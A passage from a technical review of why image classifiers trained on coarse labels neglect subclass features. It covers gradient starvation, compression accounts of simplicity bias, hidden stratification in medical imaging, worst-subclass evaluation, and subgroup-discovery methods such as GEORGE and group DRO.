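In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where the most frequent features prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. This is nearly the same as the argument about ears and fur, and it was published several years before the coarse-label theorem. They also proved, for a simple network and idealised data, that the time needed to learn a class is inversely proportional to its frequency.

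Pezeshki and colleagues generalised the idea from frequent features to strong ones. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

∂z_j* / ∂(s_i²) < 0,

which means that strengthening feature i weakens what the network finally learns about feature j. They prove that when two features overlap slightly in the training examples, the stronger one starves the weaker one. The cause is the same fading of gradients that holds back fur in the coarse-label theorem.

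The effect can be abrupt. In one small experiment, the data were points on a plane in two curved groups. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Moving the groups slightly apart opened a narrow straight gap, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training, dropout nor a different optimiser changed this.

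Pezeshki and colleagues also imagine a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book can get a perfect training score either by learning chess or by just following the arrows. They argue that learning the arrows is a problem only because training then no longer pushes the network to learn chess. The same reasoning applies to ears, which a cat-or-dog classifier should certainly use.

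If fading gradients cause the failure, keeping them from fading should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by penalising large scores, which kept the network from becoming very confident. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, and the network learned the shapes as well as the colours. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test images, so the result is stronger evidence that fading gradients cause the failure than that the penalty would work in practice.

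### What the coarse-label theorem adds

Hong and colleagues consider the papers by Shah and by Pezeshki the closest to their own, and claim four differences:

- They study how the choice of labels affects the result, while the earlier papers mainly show that simplicity bias can do harm.
- Pezeshki and colleagues' theory uses an approximation in which the network's internal features hardly change during training, so it cannot explain what a backbone learns.
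- Shah and colleagues' theorem uses the hinge loss instead of the more common cross-entropy.
- Their own data model is more realistic, because it includes a hierarchy of features.

The difference about labels matters most. In the earlier work, the labels are fixed and the data determine which feature the network learns. Hong and colleagues show that changing only the labels can change which feature it learns. The point about the approximation is also fair, but it applies only to the proof, since the experiments used ordinary networks. The choice of loss seems less important. The hinge loss ignores an example once the network classifies it by a wide enough margin, so it can also starve a feature of gradient.

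Hong and colleagues also say both papers show that networks respond weakly to features with a weak presence in the training data. That doesn't describe MNIST-CIFAR well, because the neglected half fills the bottom of every picture. It fits the 2018 paper by Tachet des Combes and colleagues much better.

### Can more data help?

In the theorem, a coarse-label network never learns the coats properly, however many photographs it gets. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) find in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that more data can move a network from a simple feature to a complex one. The two results are compatible, and the reason helps explain when coarse labels are a problem.

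Marty and colleagues treat learning as a way of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, a rule for predicting the labels and a list of corrections where the rule is uncertain or wrong. For N training examples, the expected length, apart from a constant, is

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example because p predicts less well than the best possible rule. A complex rule costs more to describe, but the cost is paid only once, while the savings grow with every example. The complex rule becomes the better choice when N exceeds

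N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

To test this, they trained networks on coloured digits with training sets of many different sizes. They estimated each feature's complexity separately, from how much data a network needed to learn it when nothing else in the image was informative. The predicted and actual training-set sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976. But real networks switched gradually, while the formula predicts a sudden change. The prediction is also partly circular, because a "simple" feature is defined here as one that a network learns quickly.

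Marty and colleagues did not vary label granularity, but their formula is easy to apply to cats and dogs. We can compare a rule that uses only ears with one that also uses coats, assuming that describing the coats of 30 cat breeds and 30 dog breeds takes 10,000 bits (an invented figure).

- **Coarse labels, no close-ups.** The ears always give the right answer, so adding coats saves nothing. The denominator is zero, and no amount of data makes the coats worth learning. This is the situation in the theorem.
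- **Coarse labels, one close-up per 1,000 photographs.** With no ears in view, the ears-only rule has to guess, which costs one bit per close-up. Coats save 0.001 bits per photograph on average, so they become worthwhile at about 10 million photographs.
- **Breed labels, no close-ups.** The ears reduce the choice to 30 breeds, which leaves log₂(30) ≈ 4.9 bits of uncertainty in every photograph. Coats remove it, so they become worthwhile at about 2,000 photographs.

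More data therefore helps only if it contains examples on which the simple feature fails. By this estimate, breed labels help as much as several thousand times more data, because the model then learns about coats from every photograph.

The formula is also consistent with the behaviour of Shah and colleagues' networks, which memorised the difficult 10% of their training examples. Those networks had enough data to learn the complex coordinates when the simple one was missing. But when the simple one was present, it handled 90% of the examples, so the complex coordinates saved only a tenth as much per example, and the networks might have needed up to ten times as much data to switch to them.

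More training data can make a network rely more on a spurious feature. In another experiment, Marty and colleagues added watermarks that revealed which source an image came from, and so helped to predict its label. The watermarks were hard to learn because there were many different ones. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the shape of the digit, as intended. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which would not help on images from a new source.

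### Tumours in infrared images

Most of this evidence comes from artificial images, but *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like the same problem in medical data. The researchers imaged slices of prostate tissue in two ways. One was the usual method, in which a dye makes the cells visible. The other recorded how strongly each point absorbed ten wavelengths of infrared light, which depends on its chemical composition. They then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to decide whether a small square of tissue contained a tumour.

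The infrared images contain more information, but networks trained on them were less accurate (76.4%) than those trained on images of stained tissue (83.9%). The margins of error overlap slightly, so the exact gap is uncertain. To check that the infrared images were good enough, Oh and colleagues trained another network to convert them into artificial stained images. A classifier trained on the converted images reached 83.2% accuracy, so the infrared images did contain the necessary information.

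The infrared networks made almost no use of how the tissue was arranged. When Oh and colleagues removed all spatial detail, leaving only the average absorption at each wavelength, and retrained the networks, accuracy fell by less than half a point. The same change lowered the accuracy of the stained-tissue networks by more than 20 points.

Their explanation is simplicity bias. The average spectrum alone was enough to classify 82.6% of the training images correctly, so the network could do well on most of them without learning anything more difficult. Colour is much less informative in stained tissue, so the networks trained on those images had to learn textures and shapes.

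The spectrum is an incomplete feature in the same sense as ear shape, because the chemistry of a tumour really is different. Small tumours are hard samples for this feature because they hardly change the average spectrum of an image, and the infrared networks were markedly worse than the stained-tissue networks at detecting them. Images with small tumours are probably the closest equivalent in real data to a fur close-up.

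But the study did not vary label granularity. Every network trained on the same two labels, "tumorous" and "non-tumorous", and the stained-tissue networks still learned to use spatial detail. Coarse labels are therefore not enough to cause the failure, and there also has to be an easy feature that predicts the label most of the time. Pathologists grade prostate tumours by how the glands are arranged, so training the infrared networks on grades would test whether finer labels make them use spatial detail.

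The infrared result is also evidence against the idea that a few hard training samples will solve the problem. The spectrum failed on about one in six training images, far more than the share of fur close-ups in any ordinary collection of cat photographs. The networks used spatial detail to fit some of these images, which raised their training accuracy by about five points but did not help on new patients.

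Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found a similar pattern in several kinds of images where fine texture matters, including tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. Their networks relied mainly on broad, gradual variations in brightness, such as shading, although the fine detail was more informative. Removing the broadest variations from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and up to 40% on altered ones, such as those with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, accuracy on ordinary test images rose by only 0.6%.

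Fur is also a fine texture, so this is some evidence that it could be at a disadvantage for reasons other than rarity. But shading is a poor guide to textiles, while ears are an excellent guide to nearly every cat photograph, so neglecting fur would barely affect a classifier's average accuracy.

### One failure or two?

The argument for treating the two as the same problem is that both arise from the same training process. A network learns whichever useful feature is easiest to learn, and once that feature fits the examples, their gradients become too small for it to learn other features from them. This happens whether the feature is part of the cat, such as an ear, or part of the background, such as a lawn. The network can't determine from a fixed set of labelled photographs which features people would consider part of a cat. On this view, a feature can be learned first because it is frequent,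 strong or simple, and finer labels are one way to keep the gradients from vanishing.

The main argument for distinguishing the two failures is that they need different treatment. Developers usually want the network to stop using a spurious feature. But the network should keep using ears, because they are the best evidence available in most photographs, and learn to use fur as well.

This mattered in practice when Oh and colleagues tried to repair the infrared networks. They tested a wide range of standard methods, several of which are meant to reduce a network's reliance on the feature it uses most. Randomly altering the spectrum during training raised accuracy from 76.4% to 79.7%, and a method that gives more weight to misclassified examples reached 80.4%. Both remained below the 83.2% shown to be possible with the converted images. They suggest that methods which penalise the spectrum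 suppress useful information along with the misleading part.

The evidence that failure after coarse-label training and shortcut learning share a mechanism is good in artificial data and suggestive in real data. This is enough reason to borrow training ideas from shortcut research, but not to assume that a remedy for spurious backgrounds will also work when ears are missing from the image. A classifier that does well on images with unusual backgrounds may still fail on close-ups.

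The two problems can also make each other worse. If most of the dogs in the training set were on lawns, the network may have learned a weak association between grass and dogs. A little grass at the edge of a close-up of a Persian cat could then mislead the network, just as a trace of dog ear does in the theorem.

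## How can an evaluation reveal the failure?

An evaluation can reveal the failure by scoring hard samples separately, because a single accuracy figure easily conceals them. Suppose 95% of the test photographs are easy and the network gets 1% of those wrong, while the other 5% are hard and it gets half of those wrong. Its overall error is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%.

A network that got 3.45% of every kind of photograph wrong would have the same score, but it would classify close-ups of fur as accurately as anything else. Hard samples are 5% of the photographs but account for 72% of the first network's mistakes.

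Scoring hard samples separately also requires enough of them. A test set of 1,000 photographs would contain only about 50, so their score would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Worst-subclass accuracy

A common way to look behind the average is to score each subclass separately and report the lowest result. If the test set has n_c photographs of subclass *c*, then

A_c = (photographs of subclass *c* given the correct superclass) / n_c

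worst-subclass accuracy = the smallest A_c.

A photograph of a Persian counts as correctly classified if the network labels it "cat", so the network does not need to identify breeds. Only the test photographs need breed labels.

*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea with loss instead of accuracy. It proves that if a group consists of several whole subgroups, its average loss cannot exceed that of the worst subgroup. Likewise, if accuracy is at least 90% on every cat breed, it is at least 90% on all the long-haired breeds combined.

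Worst-subclass accuracy reveals the failure only if hard samples are concentrated in a few subclasses, such as a breed whose long hair usually covers its ears. Fur close-ups, however, can come from any breed. If 5% of the photographs of every breed are close-ups, and the error rates are those in the example above, then every breed has an error of 3.45%. Worst-subclass accuracy is then 96.55%, the same as the average, and the failure stays hidden.

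The lowest of many scores is probably low partly by chance. If 30 breeds all have a true accuracy of 95% and each has 50 test photographs, the worst breed will typically score about 88% by chance alone. Testing that breed again on new photographs is safer than looking for an explanation right away.

### Evidence from medical images

Hidden stratification occurs when a model's good average performance hides uneven performance across unlabelled subclasses. The original evidence comes from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who studied networks that read X-rays. A medical label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, much as "dog" covers many breeds.

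One of these networks detected hip fractures. Its sensitivity, the share of real fractures it found, was 0.981 overall but only 0.900 for subtle fractures. The difference was statistically significant, but the test set had just 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure comes from about four missed cases. Sensitivity was also low, at 0.911, for cervical fractures, a less common type.

Researchers reported the AUC, or "area under the curve", for a network that detected collapsed lungs. The curve shows how many real cases the network finds as it accepts more false alarms. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 1 means every X-ray with the condition scores higher than every one without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on how common the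 condition is or on the score at which the network raises an alarm.

The AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. Because the drain is a treatment, the network did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and worst on untreated cases, which can be fatal. The overall score looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

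These failures are serious, but they are not clear examples of the failure Hong and colleagues predict. A chest drain is a spurious feature. A subtle fracture is closer to a fur close-up, because the usual signs are weak. However, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not train a second network on finer labels to see whether it would miss fewer subtle fractures.

### How to look for weak subclasses

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding subclasses on which a network does badly. All three involve examining only the test set, which takes much less work than relabelling the training set.

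**Labelling subclasses in advance.** An expert lists the subclasses that matter and labels the test images accordingly, as a radiologist did for the hip fractures. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* similarly advises developers to mark relevant subsets of a test set. However, the expert has to think of the right subclasses. For cats and dogs, the obvious subclasses are breeds, and "ears out of view" might never occur to anyone. New treatments and diseases can also make a medical list out of date.

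**Auditing errors** means having a person look through the network's mistakes for a pattern. This is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. An audit should work well in the opening example, where nearly three quarters of the mistakes are on hard samples. But if only one photograph in 1,000 were a close-up, close-ups would account for about 5% of the mistakes, and an auditor could easily overlook them.

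**Clustering** groups similar images so that a person can inspect the groups with high error. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means to the networks' representations. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so the method would have exposed the problem. On X-rays of bones and joints, it did not separate the known subclasses, whose shares in the two clusters differed by only three or four percentage points.

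Clustering a network's own representation is especially risky after coarse-label training. If the network gives nearly all cats the same representation, k-means has few differences to group them by. One solution is to cluster a different network's representation instead.

### Automatic subgroup discovery

Programs that search for weak groups have since become more elaborate. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines their target, an "error slice", as a group that is as coherent as possible and whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. Without the coherence requirement, the worst slice would be all of the model's mistakes.

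In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested this approach on medical images. They trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and malignant spots in photographs of skin. They then used a simplified version of Domino, an existing method, to sort the images into 15 groups. The sorting used each image's CLIP representation and the medical network's prediction, but not the correct diagnosis. They formed the groups on one set of images and measured performance on another.

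Their main measure was the gap between the best and worst groups,

gap = max M(s) − min M(s),

where M(s) is the accuracy in group *s*. They also measured how well the groups matched known attributes such as age, sex or the colour of a spot.

As a check, the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each mark appeared more often on images of enlarged hearts. This created four groups with known accuracies. An evaluator who knew only about the lines would have missed most of the gap, but the program recovered the true accuracies without information about either mark.

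On the unaltered X-rays, it repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were near 90%. Splitting patients by recorded attributes did not reveal any group with accuracy that low. On the skin images, it found a group of 738 images with 5% accuracy. Only 17 of them showed malignant spots, so the network must have called nearly all the harmless spots malignant.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) later examined the X-ray groups in more detail. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded attributes. In 11 of the 15 groups, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images.

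The gap is this large partly because the program groups images by the network's predictions as well as by their appearance. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the network called nearly every heart enlarged, so its accuracy of 61% matches the share of hearts that really were. The next two lowest groups also had unusually many positive predictions. Without these three groups, accuracy ranges from 83% to 92%, a narrower range than for recorded attributes. Only the lowest group had an AUC that differed significantly from the rest.

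The groups can still help evaluators decide where to look. Two of them had similar recorded attributes, but the network found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other, so the groups may differ in some unrecorded way. The network also did poorly on a group that contained many patients with pacemakers. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained it to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on enlarged and normal hearts) on known pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement may be due to chance.

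Masroor and colleagues grouped skin images by appearance alone, which avoids the problem with predictions. The AUC for malignant spots still ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the groups where it could be calculated. The groups corresponded only weakly to patients' age and sex, so an evaluation by age and sex would probably have missed much of this variation.

Such a program might find fur close-ups. They look alike, so CLIP probably gives them similar representations even if the cat-or-dog network does not. But the program might equally group the photographs by colour or background. As *HiBug2* (2025) puts it, "Error slices have no ground truths", and the field has no standard way to evaluate the methods. Researchers can plant known slices and check whether a program finds them. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, scores a method by how many of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice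 belong to the planted one. A good score is encouraging, but real slices may be subtler than planted ones.

A discovered group also needs testing on new images, because anyone who searches through enough groups will find one with a high error by luck. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats slice-discovery programs as sources of candidate groups, provided that search and validation stay separate.

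### Difficulty scores from training

Measures of how hard an image is to learn during training do not identify hard samples in the sense used here. These measures include forgetting counts, average confidence in the correct label, and learning time, which is the point after which the network always classifies the image correctly.

Different problems produce similar scores. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) examines entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy stays high for mislabelled images, but it cannot reliably distinguish them from difficult images with correct labels.

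*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* offers a partial solution. It trains a network on half of the data, then on the other half, and scores each image from the first half by how soon the network forgets it. The network forgets mislabelled images quickly. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed, this score detected the mislabelled images with an AUC of 0.94, while scores from the first stage of training reached 0.58 to 0.90.

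The same paper trained a network with coarse labels, the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, on data in which each superclass had one subclass with 500 images and others with as few as 32. Learning time distinguished common subclasses from rare ones, while the forgetting score was only weakly related to subclass size. Learning time can help identify rare subclasses, but samples from those subclasses can still be easy, such as a photograph of a rare breed with its ears in full view.

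Seedat and colleagues came closest to testing images like fur close-ups. They compared 13 difficulty scores on eight kinds of difficult image, including atypical images, which they made by shifting some pictures so that part was cut off and magnifying others to twice their size. The scores were worse at detecting atypical images than at detecting random labelling errors, and all 13 became less reliable as the share of difficult images grew.

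Difficulty scores also depend on the network, unlike properties of the image such as the visibility of a cat's ears. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two types of network on bird photographs and retinal scans, and measured how quickly each network forgot each image. On the retinal scans, these measurements had a correlation of 0.45 between two runs of one type and 0.59 between two runs of the other, but only 0.30 between the two types.

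Defining the hard set as the images that a coarse-label network gets wrong would be an even bigger mistake. Suppose two coarse-label networks differ only in their random starting weights, and each has an error rate of 5%. If they share half their mistakes, the first network scores 0% on the images it got wrong, and the second scores 50% on those same images. If the second network had trained on breed labels, the 50-point gap would look like a large benefit from fine labels, even if the labels had made no difference.

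A better measure describes the image itself. In their study of prostate tissue, Oh and colleagues combined several difficulty scores to rank the training images, but they revealed the infrared networks' weakness on small tumours with a much simpler measure, the share of the image that the tumour covers. They could calculate this share from outlines of the tumours, without using any network's predictions. For cats and dogs, the equivalent would be a note on whether the ears are visible.

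### Why might a subclass score badly?

Even a reliable low score for one subclass can have several explanations. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected rarity, inaccurate labels, subtle visual differences and spurious features. A neglected subclass feature is another possibility. The table applies these explanations to a network that does badly on Persian cats.

| Explanation | What might be happening | How to check |
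|---|---|---|
| Rarity | The training set contains few Persians | Add more Persians, labelled only "cat" |
| Wrong labels | Some photographs of Persians have the label "dog" | Ask experts to correct the labels, then retrain and retest |
| Similarity to another class | Persians have flat faces, like some dogs | See whether people make the same mistakes |
| Spurious feature | Persians often appear on lawns, like the dogs in the training set | Change the background |
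| Neglected subclass feature | Long hair covers the ears, and the network makes little use of the coat | Compare coarse and fine labels on photographs with and without visible ears |

Several of these causes can apply at once. In the X-rays of bones and joints, the AUC was 0.91 for abnormal images overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal. Either problem could have lowered the score. Rarity was not the main cause, because degenerative disease was the most common of the three labelled subclasses. The rarest, metal hardware such as screws and plates, had an AUC of 0.98.

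Statistical adjustment can rule out some explanations for a failure. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examines networks that detect abnormalities in mammograms. The networks were more likely to miss an abnormality if it involved architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. But the adjustment cannot show whether the networks failed to use a useful feature or the signs were too faint.

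### A test that separates the explanations

The most direct test is to train the same network twice on the same photographs, once with the labels "cat" and "dog" and once with breed labels, and compare the results on a set of hard test photographs chosen in advance. Because both networks would learn from the same number of Persians and the same backgrounds, rarity or a spurious feature alone could not explain a difference between them, although breed labels might change how much either one affects the results.

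People would choose the hard set by looking at the photographs, without seeing any network's answers. They would mark whether the ears and other common features are visible, and check that someone who knows the breeds can identify the breed from the photograph, because no choice of labels will help if the picture contains too little information. The test also needs easy photographs of the same breeds, so that a breed's overall difficulty does not distort the comparison.

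The quantity of interest is how much *more* fine labels help on hard samples than on easy ones:

extra gain = (coarse error − fine error on hard samples) − (coarse error − fine error on easy samples).

For example, if fine labels cut the error on hard samples from 50% to 10% and the error on easy ones from 1% to 0.9%, the extra gain on hard samples is 40 − 0.1 = 39.9 points. Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 together predict that the extra gain is positive. If fine labels only make training a little easier, the gain should be less concentrated on photographs without visible ears.

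A few more precautions would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Random subclasses.** A third network should train on cats and dogs split at random into as many classes as there are breeds. If it improves just as much on hard samples, the improvement has nothing to do with coats.
- **Matched crops.** Cropping ordinary photographs is a cheap way to produce close-ups, but it also changes the scale and sharpness. The easy set should therefore include equally tight crops that show the ears.
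- **Distractions.** Because distracting patches matter so much in the theory, the hard set should include both plain fur and fur next to something distracting, with a separate score for each.
- **Size.** With 1,000 hard samples, the margin of error on each network's score is about three points. Several runs with different starting weights would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

A positive result would show that fine labels help on photographs without the common feature. A researcher could then confirm that the network uses the coat by blurring or replacing it and checking whether the advantage disappears.

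### Does BREEDS provide this test?

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) is a set of four benchmarks with superclass tasks and known subclasses, but it tests nearly the opposite ability: whether a network can recognise subclasses that were not in its training set. For example, a network that has learned "dog" from poodles and terriers might be tested on Dalmatians. Each benchmark groups ImageNet classes into 13 to 30 superclasses, with 4 to 20 subclasses in each, and uses half of each superclass's subclasses for training and the rest for testing.

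Santurkar and colleagues first had to rearrange WordNet's label tree by appearance, because it groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings" although they look nothing alike. They then tested the tasks on people, who saw example images from two unnamed superclasses and sorted new images into one or the other. The participants' accuracy fell only slightly when the new images came from unfamiliar subclasses.

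The networks' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. In the two-group task, the best network did better than people on familiar subclasses but worse than people on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the last layer on the new subclasses recovered much, but not all, of the loss. Training methods designed to make networks more robust helped by a few percentage points at most.

A Dalmatian photographed from the front is an easy sample in the sense used here, because its ears are visible. Features learned from poodle coats will not help a network much in classifying it. A network that relied entirely on a good common feature should therefore do well on BREEDS, and the large drop suggests that these networks did not. Either they had learned a lot about the particular subclasses in their training sets, or their superclasses have no common feature as reliable as ear shape in the cat-and-dog example.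 Both possibilities are hard to reconcile with a simple account in which coarse-label networks learn the common feature and little else.

Networks trained on pictures with altered textures, one of the robustness methods, did consistently worse after last-layer retraining. This suggests that texture, such as fur, is useful for recognising these superclasses.

*Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) uses BREEDS to study coarse labels directly. Networks train on superclass labels and then have to distinguish subclasses. This measures how much subclass information the networks retain, but not whether they can still recognise the superclass when the common feature is missing.

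The BREEDS data could supply much of the proposed test, since every photograph already has both a coarse and a fine label. A researcher would need to use the same subclasses in training and testing, train a second network on the fine labels, and mark the test photographs in which the common feature is out of view.

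## What can be done when subclass labels do not exist?

A developer who has only coarse labels can estimate the subclasses, give more weight to images that the network gets wrong, change the training so that the network keeps more detail, or start from a pretrained model. The first two remedies mostly change how much each training image counts, so they need a training set with some images on which the common feature fails. The other two can preserve or supply features such as a Persian cat's coat even if every training photograph shows the ears. However, nearly all tests of these remedies involve rare groups and spurious backgrounds, not photographs that lack the common feature.

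### GEORGE

The simplest substitute for breed labels is to cluster the photographs and train on the clusters, which helped Hong and colleagues slightly on iNaturalist and not at all on ImageNet-1k. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, use clusters differently. In their method, called GEORGE, the network still learns to predict "cat" or "dog", and the clusters only determine how much each image counts. It has three steps:

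1. Train a network on the superclass labels in the usual way.
2. Compress the network's representation of each training image to one or two numbers, and cluster the images of each superclass separately. An automatic score sets the number of clusters.
3. Train a new network on the superclass labels, this time minimising the loss of whichever cluster has the highest loss.

The third step uses group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimises

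max over groups c of (1/n_c) · Σ loss(i),

where the sum runs over the n_c images *i* in group *c*. Suppose a training set has 990 Siamese cats with an average loss of 0.1 and 10 Persians with an average loss of 2. The overall average is 0.119, and the worst group's loss is 2. A change that halves the Persians' loss but raises the Siamese loss to 0.15 increases the overall average to about 0.16, so ordinary training would reject it. Group DRO would accept it, because the worst group's loss falls to 1.

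A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little to correct. In practice, the method therefore needs unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes a perfect fit harder. On CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues made this penalty 1,000 times as strong as in ordinary training.

### A rare subclass that ordinary training gets wrong

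Sohoni and colleagues show with a small example how badly ordinary training can treat a rare subclass. Each image consists of two numbers, and each superclass contains two subclasses, which are tight Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of points around these centres:

| Superclass | Common subclass | Rare subclass |
|---|---|---|
| + | (4, 4) | (−4, 2) |
| − | (−4, −4) | (4, −2) |

The second number is enough to classify every cloud, since it is positive for one superclass and negative for the other. For the common subclasses, the first number works just as well. As the share α of the rare subclasses shrinks, a linear classifier with ordinary training approaches the rule "answer + if the sum of the two numbers is positive". This rule separates the common clouds as widely as possible, but it misclassifies both rare clouds, because −4 + 2 is negative and 4 − 2 is positive.

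Group DRO finds a different line, with the rule "answer + if four times the second number exceeds the first". All four centres are on the correct side of this line and equally far from it. In this example, accuracy on the rare subclasses is of order α with ordinary training and 1 minus a term of order α with group DRO.

The classifier fails here because it gives too much weight to the first number, which acts like a spurious background, not because it failed to learn a feature unique to the rare subclass. In Hong and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, all breeds are equally common and all training pictures are easy, so every breed has about the same loss throughout training. Group DRO would then behave almost exactly like ordinary coarse-label training, even with perfect breed labels.

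### What GEORGE achieved

Across four datasets, GEORGE cut the worst-subclass error by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true subclass labels. Both reductions varied widely between datasets.

| Worst-subclass score | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Group DRO, true subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (accuracy) | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Handwritten digits, few 8s (accuracy) | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
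| CelebA hair colour (accuracy) | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin spots that needed a biopsy (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

The cost in overall accuracy was small: 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA.

On the skin images, even the true subclass labels didn't help. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish rarity, which group DRO can correct for, from "inherent hardness", the lowest worst-subclass error that any classifier of a given type could reach. If a close-up of fur is too blurred for anyone to identify the animal, no training method will make it identifiable.

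The clusters were still useful for evaluation. In 70% of the runs on skin images, one cluster of harmless spots consisted mostly of spots that had needed a biopsy, although the program was given no information about biopsies. On average across the datasets, the worst cluster's accuracy was also much closer than the overall accuracy to the true worst-subclass accuracy.

### Can clusters reveal what the network ignores?

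GEORGE clusters the representation of a network trained on coarse labels, so it can only find subclasses that this network already separates to some extent.

Sohoni and colleagues reply that the subclasses that matter, those on which the network's accuracy differs, must be at least partly separable in its representation. If two subclasses had identical representations, the network would classify them identically and be equally accurate on both. For example, suppose a superclass has two subclasses of equal size, and the network correctly classifies 90% of one and 60% of the other. The second subclass then accounts for 80% of the errors, so separating right answers from wrong ones already gives a rough estimate of the subclasses.

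This argument is good when the gap shows up in the training set, but it does not help when the gap appears only at test time, as it does when the training set has no close-ups. But the clusters don't have to be breeds. If the training set contains some close-ups that the network gets wrong, GEORGE might group them as "cats without visible ears", and group DRO would then give them more weight. That is probably GEORGE's best chance of teaching the network to use fur.

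GEORGE's clusters were poor on CelebA. Blond men make up 6% of blond people in the training set, and the cluster that best matched them could be as little as 14% blond men. GEORGE also did badly compared with group DRO on superclasses or random groups, so the clusters may explain little of its gain over ordinary training.

Sohoni and colleagues then clustered the CelebA images using BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. The best cluster was now at least 93% blond men, and worst-subclass accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% reached with true labels. But BiT did worse than the original method on the other three datasets, and on the digits it never put the 8s in their own cluster. A developer relying on GEORGE's automatic score would also have rejected the BiT clusters on CelebA, so without subclass labels they might not know which representation to choose.

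*CLUBench* (2026), a comparison of clustering methods, similarly found that simple methods such as k-means often rival specialised ones when they start from a good pretrained representation. It warns that the pretraining may already have encoded some of the classes. This helps a developer, but it means the subclass information came from someone else's labels.

### Splitting the training set by mistakes

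*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) replaces clustering with a simpler signal: whether the network classifies a training image correctly. In the first round, the network learns the labels "cat" and "dog". Cats that it classifies correctly become "easy cats", the others become "hard cats", and the dogs are split the same way. In the second round, the network learns these four labels, and a third round can split them into eight. Each later round trains only the new output layers at first, then the whole network. At test time, the highest-scoring label determines the answer, with "hard cat" counting as "cat".

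The method relies on simplicity bias. Garg and colleagues assume that after the first round the network's answer follows the spurious feature with probability 1 − ε. If that feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training images, then the share of the network's mistakes that come from the minority, where the two disagree, is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the minority makes up 5% of the images but 72% of the mistakes.

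The first split put 82% of the landbirds photographed over water in the hard landbird group, and 73% of the blond men in the hard blond group. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, far above GEORGE's results with its original clusters. ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions used for each prediction, reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

On a five-class version of Colored MNIST, the new method scored 72.9%, below GEORGE's 76.4% but far above ordinary training, which scored zero. On the digits with few 8s, it put 71% of the 8s in the hard group, but its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, about the same as ordinary training, so finding a weak group is not enough to improve accuracy on it.

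Unlike GEORGE, the method changes the labels as well as the weights, so the network has to learn what distinguishes a hard cat from a hard dog. This could help with fur close-ups, because when neither animal's ears are visible, the coat is one of the few things left to learn. But the training set must contain close-ups, and the network must misclassify them in the first round. If it has already memorised them, the method treats them as easy.

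### Better features or better weights?

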